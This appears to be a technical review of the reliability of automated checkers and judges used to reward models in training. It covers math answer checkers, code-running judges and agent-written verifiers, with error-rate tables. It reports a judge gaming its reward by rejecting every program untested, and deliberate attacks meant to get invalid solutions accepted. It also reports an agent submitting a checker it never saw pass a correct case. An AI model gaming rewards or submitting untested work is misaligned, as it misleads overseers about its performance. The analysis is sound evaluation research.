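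Not every checker is meant to handle every rewrite. For example, a program that only tidies up strings may rely on other code to extract the final answer from its box. Xin therefore drew up a contract matrix, which lists the kinds of rewrite each checker is meant to handle, and counted a rejection as an error only if the matrix listed that kind of rewrite for that checker. The entries are Xin's judgements, published so that others can contest them.

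The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites within their contracts. Xin describes this as a comparison on identical inputs, but the contracts differ in size. The last column below also includes the rewrites outside each contract, using rejection rates that Xin reports separately.

| Checker | Rewrites within contract | Accepted, within contract | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
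|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade (strings, then numbers, then algebra) | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The contract figure measures whether a program does what its developers intended, which helps someone who wants to fix it. The last column is closer to what matters in training, because a policy gets no reward for a correct answer outside the contract.

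The string normaliser no longer outperforms the cascade when both are run on the same inputs. The cascade's only failures are the crashes described earlier. It crashes on 12.7% of rewrites, and the string normaliser rejects almost exactly the same ones. Where the cascade returned a verdict, the two checkers disagreed on only 0.4% of rewrites. If the training code treats a crash as a rejection, a policy would get nearly the same rewards from either checker.

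The averages also depend on how many rewrites of each kind Xin generated. Half of the 31,266 rewrites change only whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejects 37.2% of these, which accounts for 93% of its errors. If they were excluded, it would accept 97% of the remaining rewrites and the string normaliser only 78%, reversing their ranking. The next table shows why, with an asterisk marking rewrites outside a checker's contract. The LaTeX figure for fractions and decimals is derived from that setting's total number of errors.

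| Rejected (%) | Number of rewrites | Math-Verify, LaTeX | String normaliser | Math-Verify, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2 | 4.4 | 50.0 |
| Fractions and decimals | 1,725 | about 0 | 25.4 | 19.1 |
| Square roots | 404 | 0.2 | 35.1 | 31.4* |
| Sets | 634 | 37.5 | 100* | 97.5* |
| Unreduced fractions | 2,062 | 0.0 | 100* | 100* |

Which checker is better therefore depends on the answers it will receive. If the training code already strips stray punctuation, the LaTeX setting is the better choice. Huang and colleagues collected real answers on five datasets, and Math-Verify had higher recall than Verl, another string-based checker, on all of them. Only 0.1% of reference answers in the existing datasets use set or interval notation, so Xin had to write extra examples to test it. A checker that handles this notation badly would score almost the same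 on average over ordinary problems, but it could ruin training on a dataset about solving inequalities.

Certified labels guarantee that two expressions have the same value, but not that both answer the question. For example, 2/4 equals 1/2 but is wrong if the question asks for lowest terms. The mix of rewrites also differs from the mix of forms in real outputs. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejects 20% of the rewrites, while Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected only 5% to 12% of real correct answers in mathematics. This is evidence against Xin's suggestion that the measured rates are a lower bound on the false negative rates for real outputs. The audit is better for finding which forms a checker wrongly rejects than for predicting how often it will fail. To predict the failure rate, an evaluator would weight the rate for each form by its frequency in the policy's outputs.

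### Why a tolerance accepts wrong integers

Rewrites that change the meaning exposed a false positive in the cascade. To allow for rounding, it accepts a number a when its relative distance from the reference g is at most one in ten thousand:

|a − g| / |g| ≤ 0.0001

For an answer that is off by one, the left side is 1/g. This is slightly above the limit at g = 9,999, so the cascade rejects the answer, but at g = 10,000 it equals the limit and the cascade accepts the answer. The margin grows with the reference, so at g = 1,000,000 the cascade accepts all 200 wrong integers within 100 of the right answer.

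Xin tested the cascade on 1,287 off-by-one answers. It rejected all 1,081 with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more, for an overall false positive rate of 16.0%. That rate is the share of references that reached 10,000, so it depends on the dataset. If only 2% of references were that large, the same checker would accept 2% of off-by-one answers. Requiring exact equality when the reference is an integer would remove the error.

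This problem could not have shown up in the test on equivalent rewrites, where the cascade had a perfect record. All of those answers were correct, so a checker that accepts everything would have had the same record.

### The other VerifyBench, by discipline

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built the separate *VerifyBench* mentioned earlier. They collected about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had one model, QwQ-32B, answer them. Two people labelled each answer and another person reviewed the labels. A third VerifyBench, Principia VerifyBench, is a set of 168 items in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026).

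Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall for each discipline, but they give the share of correct answers only overall, at 45%. The counts for each discipline can be worked out from the published percentages. For example, every recall in mathematics corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 362. The true negative rates below follow from these counts and apply to checkers that saw the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens (word pieces).

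| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers / all answers | 362 / 999 | 343 / 995 | 112 / 249 | 876 / 997 |
| Accuracy of best constant verdict | 64% | 66% | 55% | 88% |
| xVerify-8B (trained checker): accuracy | 81.6% | 96.3% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| xVerify-8B: recall | 55.8% | 96.5% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| xVerify-8B: true negative rate | 96% | 96% | 88% | 92% |
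| Qwen3-14B (general model): accuracy | 85.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-14B: recall | 80.1% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-14B: true negative rate | 88% | 91% | 77% | 86% |

The biology percentages are consistent with a sample of only 249 answers, although Li and colleagues describe about 1,000 questions per discipline. The recall figures for two other xVerify models are swapped between two of the results tables, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which model.

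A checker that accepted every physics answer would be 88% accurate. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in physics is more than four points higher than xVerify-8B's, but both have a balanced accuracy of 92%. The trained checker general-verifier is also more accurate than xVerify-8B, at 94.3%, but it accepts about 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 8% for xVerify-8B. There are only 121 wrong answers in physics, so each one changes the true negative rate by 0.8 points.

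xVerify-8B has an overall recall of 85%, but more than half of the correct answers it was tested on are in physics. Its recall in mathematics is 56%. The similar xVerify-3B has a recall of 57% on these mathematics questions, while Huang and colleagues measured 92% to 99% on their four mathematics datasets. Li and colleagues chose harder questions with more open-ended answers, which may explain much of the gap. The two studies also differ in which model wrote the answers, what the checker saw and who supplied the labels. Knowing that a new set of problems is in mathematics is therefore not enough to predict how well a checker will do on it.

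An earlier preprint of the benchmark describes the trained checkers' lead in accuracy as a lead in precision, but the two measures can behave very differently. The precision of xVerify-8B rises from 89% in mathematics to 99% in physics because the base rate is higher, even though its true negative rate falls from 96% to 92%.

The limit on output length can affect a checker's results more than the discipline does. When Li and colleagues limited output to 8 tokens, the xVerify models kept nearly the same accuracy, but general-verifier and all three Qwen3 models returned no valid verdicts because they write out their reasoning first.

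## Judges that can run code

A language model that judges an answer only by reading it can miss mistakes that a simple calculation would reveal. Some developers therefore give the judge a code interpreter so that it can do calculations and run tests. This prevents some errors but introduces others, because the judge may write faulty code, test the wrong thing or run out of time before it reaches a verdict.

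### From output to verdict

The judge reads the task and the output, decides what to check, writes a short program, runs it and reads the result. It can repeat this several times before giving its verdict. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small judges called TIR-Judge to work this way. In one of their examples, the task is to write a letter entirely in capitals that contains at least 40 Os. A judge without code counted 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second, then preferred the second. TIR-Judge ran code that counted 58 and 60 and found that the second response was not entirely in capitals, so it preferred the first.

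The judge in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps to check, works through them with at most three Python runs, and then gives a verdict. It does this twice for each solution, forward from the problem and backward from the answer, which takes 323 seconds compared with 119 for the base model. Other judges use a browser in much the same way, and some developers have agents write a reusable checking program. The judges in this section instead write new code for every output.

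### What execution adds to precision and costs in recall

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested a model with one billion parameters as a judge of solutions to 500 mathematics problems, with and without code execution. With execution, the model also writes four Python programs to check each solution, and a filter rejects the solution unless at least one program confirms it. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply a base rate of about 27% in both tests, so the other figures can be calculated.

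| Per 1,000 solutions | Correct accepted (of 269) | Incorrect accepted (of 731) | Precision | Recall | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 209 | 131 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Judge and code filter | 200 | 61 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The filter rejects about 70 incorrect solutions that the judge had accepted, along with 9 correct ones. It cannot raise recall, because it can only overturn acceptances. The gain seems to come from running code. When the judge had to pick the best of 64 solutions, a second round of judging without code raised the share of problems solved from 45.4% to 46.0%, while the code filter raised it to 50.6%.

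Kang and colleagues blame most of the lost correct solutions on faulty checking code. In one case, the program compared two formulas with a test that can fail when equivalent formulas are written differently. The judge had in effect written a rule-based checker with the same weakness as those in the previous section.

They also compared the small model's code with a larger model's, counting rejection as the positive class. Precision was 0.87 and recall was 0.69, which means that the small model's code accepted 31% of the solutions that the larger model's code rejected. They read the low recall as a sign that the small model's code rejects correct solutions, but such errors lower precision instead.

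The other two studies don't report precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues had their judge choose the best of 128 solutions to each of the same 500 problems. The base model chose a correct solution for 72.4% of problems. The staged procedure raised this to 77.4% without Python and 79.0% with it, so most of the improvement came from the procedure. With 64 solutions per problem, Python added 0.2 points, or one problem.

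TIR-Judge beat judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring responses one at a time and 7.7% when comparing them in pairs. Both figures measure how often the judge ranks the better response higher, not its error rates at a cutoff. Access to code did not help untrained models much. With it, Qwen3-8B fell from 61.1% to 56.7% when scoring single responses on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers. Judges that Xu and colleagues trained on the same data but without code execution did slightly better on chat and safety. A developer should therefore test a judge with and without code on each component.

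### USACO-JUDGE: a test set with both kinds of program

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces USACO-JUDGE, which measures how well judges recognise correct and faulty programs. It contains 900 C++ programs, written by five language models and five human programmers, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. Two-thirds of the programs for each problem failed the official tests, so a judge that rejects every program is 66.7% accurate.

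The faulty programs range from ones that fail most tests to ones that almost pass. For the 21 hard problems, equal numbers come from each of five score bands. A set made up mostly of obvious failures would make a judge look better at catching subtle bugs than it is. Deng and colleagues also removed duplicates that differed only in details such as variable names, and reran every program to confirm its score.

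The judge sees the problem and the program and can run its own tests, but it has no access to the official ones. If it rejects a program for anything other than a compile error, it has to supply code that generates a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Competitive programmers wrote validators that check whether each input is legal, and a reference solution supplies the right output. A working counterexample proves that a rejection was right. Acceptances can't be proved this way, because failing to find a bug doesn't prove that there is none.

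The next table covers the hard problems. ARBITER is a version of Qwen3.6-35B that Deng and colleagues trained for this task. The last two columns can be calculated approximately from the precision, recall and class counts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | 47.7% | 24.6% | 13% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, with tools | 59.2% | 61.4% | 21% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no tools | 53.3% | 50.9% | 22% | 0.29 |
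| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with tools | 63.1% | 86.2% | 25% | 0.61 |
| ARBITER, with tools | 83.4% | 67.3% | 7% | 0.61 |

Tools raised both precision and recall here, so the loss of recall in *T1* comes from using code only as a veto. With tools, the untrained judges accepted more faulty programs, but their precision still rose because they accepted many more correct ones.

The hard part of UOJ-Bench contains only faulty programs, so a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Qwen3.6-35B rejected 88% of these programs without tools and 67% with them, so on this set alone, tools would appear to make it a worse judge.

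ARBITER and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with tools have the same J, but ARBITER is about seven points more accurate because it rejects more programs, and two thirds of all the programs judged are faulty.

These rates also depend on which model wrote the programs. In a separate experiment on the same 39 problems, two models revised their programs using ARBITER's feedback. ARBITER accepted 2.7% of the faulty programs by Qwen3.6-35B and 9.7% of those by GPT-OSS-120B, whose programs were correct more often. It also accepted 6.3% of the faulty programs from a 235-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.6% from a 30-billion-parameter one. If stronger models make subtler mistakes, a judge's false positive rate will rise as the policy improves.

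### Training reward can rise while accuracy stays flat

Deng and colleagues first rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of runs with no tool calls rose from 45% to over 70%.

The likely explanation is that 85% of the training programs were faulty. A judge could be right about 85% of them by rejecting every program without testing it.

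The final reward makes unsupported rejections much less attractive. Accepting a correct program earns 1.00. Rejecting a faulty one earns up to 1.00 with a working counterexample, but only about 0.20 with a legal input that fails to break the program.

This creates an incentive to accept doubtful programs. Suppose the judge suspects a bug but can't trigger it, and the program is correct with probability p. The judge's expected reward is p if it accepts and about 0.2(1 − p) if it rejects, assuming partial credit goes only to correct rejections. Accepting therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above about 1/6.

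### A penalty on false acceptances

To discourage such guesses, Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the judge accepted a faulty program. In the calculation above, this penalty raises the threshold for accepting from 17% to about 41%. They compared runs with and without the penalty after 80 training steps. The counts below are for the hard problems and are calculated from the published percentages.

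| | Correct accepted (of 210) | Faulty accepted (of 420) | Precision | Recall | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 161 | 46 | 77.78% | 76.67% | 11.0% | 0.66 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 132 | 31 | 80.98% | 62.86% | 7.4% | 0.55 |

The penalty prevented 15 false acceptances but caused 29 more false rejections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is and on the base rate of correct programs. If both errors are equally harmful, the penalty helps only when fewer than about 21% of programs are correct, because it lowers recall by 13.8 points and the false positive rate by only 3.6. Even at a base rate of 2%, precision would rise only from 12.5% to 14.8%.

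Deng and colleagues trained the final ARBITER without the penalty, but a developer might still want it if false acceptances are especially harmful. When a judge guides repairs, for example, accepting a faulty program ends the repair too early.

The loss of recall is much better established than the gain in precision. If the programs are treated as independent, the 3.2-point gain in precision is smaller than its standard error of about four points, while the drop in recall is about three times its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since 30 of the programs came from each hard problem and the comparison uses one training run per setting.

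The balance between precision and recall can also shift without a penalty. The final ARBITER has higher precision and lower recall than the 80-step version trained on the same reward. Comparing a penalised model with an unpenalised one from a different point in training would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of the amount of training.

### Where labels for code come from

The labels in USACO-JUDGE come mainly from official tests, but a test suite is itself a checker and can accept faulty programs. ARBITER found bugs in two programs with full marks. One contained an unnecessary loop that would run 40 billion times if all 200,000 cows in the input had the same strategy. The other used zero to mean "no constraint", although zero was a legal constraint, and a three-line input could break it. The hard part of UOJ-Bench consists of 1,046 programs, each of which passed the standard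 tests before another user found an input that broke it.

Deng and colleagues count an officially accepted program as faulty once a validated counterexample breaks it. This corrects the labels only for bugs that someone manages to trigger. If a judge rightly rejects an accepted program but finds no input that breaks it, the rejection still counts as a false negative. To compare judges fairly, an evaluator should pool the counterexamples from all of them, correct the labels once, and score every judge against those labels.

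A longer test suite catches more bugs but can also reject correct programs, for instance by testing behaviour the task never specified. In Zhang's audit, described earlier, about 48% of the programs that passed the short MBPP tests but failed the longer suite were confirmed wrong. The 95% interval was 36.4% to 60.5%, and the figures for two other model families were 45.37% and 62.78%.

Suppose a judge accepts 100 programs of this kind and an evaluator labels them using the longer suite. All 100 would count as false positives, although an audit might confirm only about 48. The other 52 are not necessarily correct, so the true number of false positives is between about 48 and 100. The longer suite helps find disputed programs, but someone still has to inspect them.

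For 313 of 378 tasks, the longer suite contains none of the original tests, so passing it doesn't guarantee passing the original suite.

Errors from weak tests are concentrated in particular tasks, because a gap in a task's tests lets the same wrong program pass every time. Zhang found a way to locate these tasks before training with little compute. The untrained model writes 16 solutions to each task, and the evaluator counts how many pass the original tests but fail the longer suite. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of mistaken reward given on each task during training. False positives in a code component should therefore be reported by task as well as on average.

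Weak tests did little measurable harm to the trained models in this experiment. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained on the longer suite finished only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks. The models were small and trained for 400 steps, and their final scores came from the longer suite, which may have errors of its own.

### What to log beside the verdict

For each item, an evaluator should record the number of tool calls, any execution errors, and whether the run ended with a verdict or hit a limit on time, length or tool calls. These records help separate poor judgment from technical failure.

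In one ARBITER training run, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8% over 100 steps. The share of faulty programs that the judge accepted fell from 17.7% to 11.3%. But as its responses grew longer, the share of faulty programs on which its run was cut short rose from 4.5% to 17.7%. Nearly all the interruptions were time-outs. The rate of successful counterexamples barely changed because the two effects cancelled out.

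Missing verdicts can also make published metrics inconsistent. For Qwen3.6-35B with tools, the precision and recall on hard problems imply an accuracy of about 73%, but the reported accuracy is 65.3%. The gap would be explained if the judge gave no verdict on about 48 faulty programs, since missing verdicts lower accuracy without adding false acceptances. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which sometimes did worse with tools because it kept making calls until it reached the limit.

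Counting execution errors alone may not help much in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, 9.6% of Python calls failed when the final verdict was right and 10.6% when it was wrong. The number of calls differed more, with a median of one for right verdicts and zero for wrong ones, so at least half of the wrong verdicts involved no code. The logs combine false positives and false negatives, and separating them would show whether skipping the code mostly leads the judge to accept faulty solutions or to reject correct ones.

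If the judge has to supply counterexamples, the log should also record where each attempt failed. Out of every 100 faulty programs on the hard problems, Qwen3.6-35B with tools made no attempt on about 30. On another 8, its generator crashed or produced an illegal input, and on 16 the input was legal but did not make the program fail. It succeeded on the remaining 46. Better code generation could therefore fix only a small part of these failures.

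Logging whether the program compiles is also useful. Three programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's explanations and found 65 incorrect. Of those, 21 described how a program would behave when run, although it did not compile.

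## VerifierBench: checkers written by agents for tool calls, application states and code changes

The judges in the previous section write new code for every output. An agent can instead write one checking program per task before any output exists, and a training run can reuse it for every attempt. This saves work, but a mistake in the program affects all attempts at the task. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such programs are. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Liu and colleagues.

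### What the agent has to write

For each task, the agent writes a program that returns pass or fail. It gets the instruction and environment it would need to do the task itself, and a description of the input the program will receive. Yin and colleagues then freeze the program and run it on test cases. The agent sees neither these cases nor the benchmark's own checker, so it can test its program only on solutions it makes up.

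An agent doing a task needs to find only one valid solution, but a checker has to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. If a customer asks to cancel a booking, the checker should accept the right cancellation whether the agent looked the booking up once or twice, and reject the cancellation of any other booking. Whoever writes the checker has to work out from the instruction and the rules which differences matter.

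The 222 tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks and form three components. Tool-call tasks require particular function calls, and the checker receives the text of the calls and their arguments. State tasks take place in simulated applications, such as a bank's customer system. The checker usually receives a record of the agent's actions, which it can replay to inspect the resulting data. Code tasks require a repair to a software project, and the checker receives the proposed change and a copy of the project.

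| Component | Tasks | Correct cases | Incorrect cases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 734 | 2,214 | 25% |
| Application states | 80 | 642 | 769 | 45% |
| Code changes | 47 | 190 | 444 | 30% |
| All | 222 | 1,566 | 3,427 | 31% |

The correct cases are 222 reference solutions, one per task, and 1,344 valid variants. Of the variants, 840 change only details such as formatting, and 504 solve the task in a different way. The incorrect cases are 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or a single wrong value, and 798 attacks, which are deliberate attempts to get an invalid solution accepted.

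VerifierBench includes valid variants to detect checkers that are too narrow. A checker that accepted only the exact reference solution would have perfect recall if that solution were the only correct case for each task. On VerifierBench, it would accept 222 of 1,566 correct cases, a recall of 14%.

### Auditing the labels and the original checkers

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from seven benchmarks, each with its own checker. They labelled every case as they built it, based on the task's requirements and the change they had made to the solution. Both the labels and the original checkers could be wrong, so the team applied six checks.

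1. **Replay.** They ran the original checker on every case and compared its verdict with the label. When the two disagreed, they went back to the task's requirements to decide which was wrong.
2. **Repeatability.** They ran the checker again on the same case from the same starting state. A task failed if the verdict changed.
3. **Provenance.** They linked every recorded verdict to the exact contents of the case and the version of the checker, so that a later edit could not leave a label attached to the wrong case.
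4. **Consistency of inputs and labels.** They looked for cases of the same task that show the checker identical information but have opposite labels. No checker could get both right.
5. **Trivial baselines.** They confirmed that each task's cases expose three useless checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation testing.** They changed one condition in the original checker and confirmed that at least one case then got a different verdict. If no verdict changed, the cases could not show whether an agent's program had left that condition out. They did this with 1,410 altered checkers, and the cases exposed all of them.

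The audit removed 45 tasks because of defects in the original checkers or answer keys.

| Source | Tasks removed | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 35 | Skipped tests counted as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | A browser that failed to start counted as a pass |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Repeated runs gave opposite verdicts |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 5 | The answer key contradicted the rules on default arguments |
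| SWE-bench Verified (code changes) | 3 | The checker misread test output and gave full credit for an empty report |

These 37 were all the Terminal-Bench tasks in the collection, so the finished benchmark has none from that source. One faulty program for reading test results led to 35 of the exclusions. Such a defect can also be repaired, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of another coding benchmark, describes fixing a similar program that had dropped test failures on 47 tasks.

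After the audit, every label matches the verdict of the benchmark's own checker. A score therefore measures agreement with that checker, and any defect in the checker that none of the cases test remains hidden. VerifierBench takes 28 of its tasks from AppWorld, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that AppWorld's tests accept some runs that also make a change nobody requested.

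The number of defects an audit finds also depends on which cases and tasks the auditors choose. Yin and colleagues used 32 tasks from τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and removed none of them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, audited 146 τ²-bench tasks by removing a step from the reference solution or changing one value. The official checker accepted at least one of these faulty solutions on 33 tasks, and on another 24 its comparison of the data could not distinguish a correct run from one that did nothing.

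### Averaging by task and counting missing verdicts

For each task, Yin and colleagues calculate the program's true positive rate and true negative rate as percentages. They average each rate over the 222 tasks and combine the two averages:

score = TPR + TNR − 100

If every case gets a verdict, this is Youden's J on a scale where a perfect set of programs scores 100.

Averaging by task stops the tasks with the most cases from dominating. The benchmark's builders chose the number of cases per task, which is unrelated to how often a task comes up in training. Tool-call tasks are 43% of all tasks but supply 65% of the incorrect cases. Claude Opus 4.8's programs reject only 75.9% of incorrect tool calls, compared with at least 93% of the incorrect cases in the other two components. Its true negative rate is therefore 86.3% when averaged over tasks, but would be 82.4% if every case counted equally.

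Some programs crash, run out of time or return something other than a pass or a fail, and sometimes the agent delivers no program. These cases stay in the denominator and count as errors, so a model that never returned a verdict would score −100. *Veritas* shows how much this rule can matter. On 33 tasks from a newer version of Terminal-Bench, programs produced with an agent tool called Pi had a kappa of 0.67 with the labels on the cases they judged, the best agreement of any tool. But they gave no verdict on 67 of 189 cases, and when Zhang and colleagues counted these as errors, kappa fell to 0.05.

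For a developer predicting the effect on training, this rule treats crashes on incorrect solutions too harshly. If the training code gives no reward after a crash, such a crash has the same effect as rejecting the solution. The next table shows how the choice of how to count crashes affects the results for three models, which are calculated from the published counts with every case weighted equally.

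| Model | Incorrect cases without a verdict | Score if they count as errors | Score if they count as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 10 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 300 | 44.7 | 53.4 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro moves from five points behind Claude Opus 4.8 to two points ahead. The rule also creates an odd incentive, because a program that catches its own error and returns a fail gets credit on every incorrect case, while one that crashes gets none. VerifierBench reports passes, fails and missing verdicts separately for each class, so readers can apply whichever rule fits their training code.

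Errors in the evaluation itself can also cause missing or invalid verdicts. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of software written by agents, reports that it had counted 323 agent-written tests as invalid, 282 of them because of a bug in its evaluation code.

### Results for 19 models

Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same harness, Pi. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The first four rows below show the highest scores, and the last row shows the lowest.

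| Model | Score | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Attacks accepted (%) | Score, tool calls | Score, states | Score, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 62.1 | 67.4 | 94.6 | 7.4 | 83.0 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 13.5 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 13.4 | 72.8 | 16.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 52.9 | 56.8 | 96.0 | 0.8 | 85.2 | 16.1 | 50.1 |
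| Kimi K2.6 | 35.2 | 52.5 | 82.7 | 4.6 | 79.6 | −5.6 | 15.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 21.1 | 89.5 | 3.7 | 26.9 | 0.8 | −5.6 |

Every model's programs reject incorrect solutions more reliably than they accept correct ones. Across the 19 models, true negative rates range from 79.2% to 96.3%, and true positive rates from 21.1% to 70.2%. Most of this gap comes from state and code tasks. The average true positive rate is 79.2% on tool calls, 27.7% on state tasks and 40.2% on code, while the average true negative rate is between 85% and 91% on all three. On tool calls, eight of the models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones.

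The overall score is therefore a poor guide to performance on any single component. Kimi K2.6 ranks third on tool calls and seventeenth on state tasks, where its negative score means programs that reject everything would have done better. The components also differ in their source benchmarks and mix of cases, so the gaps between them don't show that checking states is harder in general.

Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.0 in Pi and 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol scores 52.9 in Pi and 26.2 in Codex. The harnesses ran with different prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so each score reflects the whole configuration, not just the model.

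Small differences between models mean little, because Yin and colleagues had each configuration write its programs only once and did not test the differences for significance. There are 1,566 correct cases, but a program usually accepts either all or none of the correct cases for its task, so the effective sample size is closer to 222, the number of tasks. For GPT-6-astra, this puts the standard error of the true positive rate at about three points, compared with about one point if the cases were independent. Results also vary when the whole process is repeated. In *Veritas*, two runs of the same configuration differed in kappa by 0.08.

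### Programs that reject everything

Yin and colleagues found that most false rejections come from programs that reject every case of their task. In the records they analysed for nine models, such programs produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. When they had GPT-6-astra write a new set of 222 programs at low reasoning effort, 75 rejected every case and produced 551 of the 587 false rejections. The figures for the other 147 programs can be calculated from the published averages.

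| Programs by GPT-6-astra | Tasks | TPR | TNR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected every case | 75 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| All others | 147 | 97% | 92% | 89 |
| Average | 222 | 64% | 95% | 59 |

The true positive rate of 64% is an average over two thirds of the programs, which accept nearly all correct solutions, and the other third, which accept none. It is therefore not the chance that a correct solution to any particular task earns its reward. In training, the programs that accept no correct solutions give every answer the same reward, so the developer loses a third of the tasks, but the policy doesn't learn anything false from them.

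The programs that reject everything make the others look stricter than they are. Excluding them raises the average false positive rate from 5% to almost 8%, and the share of attacks accepted from 7.3% to 11%.

A low false positive rate therefore doesn't show that a checker is good unless recall is reported with it. On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's programs accepted 0.0% of attacks but only 23.0% of correct solutions. On code tasks, 17 of the 19 models accepted 0.0% of attacks, while their scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9. A missing verdict doesn't count as an accepted attack, so a program that always crashes would have a false positive rate of 0.0%.

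Attacks are still worth reporting separately from ordinary errors. In the main results, with every case weighted equally, GPT-6-astra's programs accepted 5.5% of ordinary errors and 10.5% of attacks, so a combined rate would depend on how many attacks the benchmark's builders chose to include.

Programs that reject everything also make the valid variants less informative. In the same results, GPT-6-astra's programs accepted 69% of the reference solutions, 68% of the cosmetic variants, which changed only details, and 57% of the alternative solutions. The cosmetic variants barely changed the measured recall because a program that rejects one usually rejects the reference solution too. The alternative solutions revealed more failures, though part of the difference may be because they come from harder tasks. One solution known to be correct is enough to expose most of the failures, but a developer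 with a new task may not have one.

### How an incomplete list rejected nine correct solutions

In one banking task, the agent has to submit a credit card application for a customer and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The checker that GPT-6-astra wrote in Claude Code has an allowlist of tools and treats the use of any other tool as an unauthorised change to the data. The list omits a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the task permits this tool and it only reads data.

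All nine correct cases include this lookup. The program rejects each of them before examining the application or the recorded reason, so its true positive rate on the task is zero. Because all nine false rejections have the same cause, more correct cases with this lookup would add no new information.

The agent's own testing missed the problem for two reasons. First, the correct solution it made up did not include the lookup, so even a successful test would not have revealed the gap in the list. Second, the test failed because the agent had already used up its allowed runs in the environment, so its program could not replay the solution. The agent acknowledged that it had never seen its program accept a correct solution, but submitted the program anyway.

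Yin and colleagues examined 16 checkers written by GPT-6-astra and traced their false rejections to conditions that the task did not impose. Eight of the checkers, including the one described above, had never passed a complete test on a correct solution. The other eight had passed, but only on solutions that happened to satisfy the extra condition. One of these rejected any code change that touched a file named `__init__.py`. All four correct changes edited such a file, while the agent's own test solution edited a different file. The researchers picked these checkers to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each problem is.

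A test can reveal such a condition only by varying something the task leaves open. Zhang and colleagues generate such cases automatically for τ²-bench by adding a harmless step, like an extra read-only call, to a correct solution.

### Whether agent-written checkers are usually too strict

*Veritas* also found that agents write checkers that are too strict. Its tool gives the agent extra instructions for writing checkers. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, the resulting checkers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In few of these errors did the checker fail to give a verdict. An audit of another benchmark's official checkers found the opposite pattern. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived review, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

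Checkers written by people can be too strict as well. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a review in which OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. But OpenAI had picked tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. Tasks whose tests reject correct solutions are more likely to be in that group, so the share among all 500 tasks in the benchmark could be much lower.

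One study seems to show the opposite, that agents write tests that are mostly valid but too weak. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications. On average, 88% of the tests passed on the correct program, but even the best agent's suites caught only 55% of the faulty programs.

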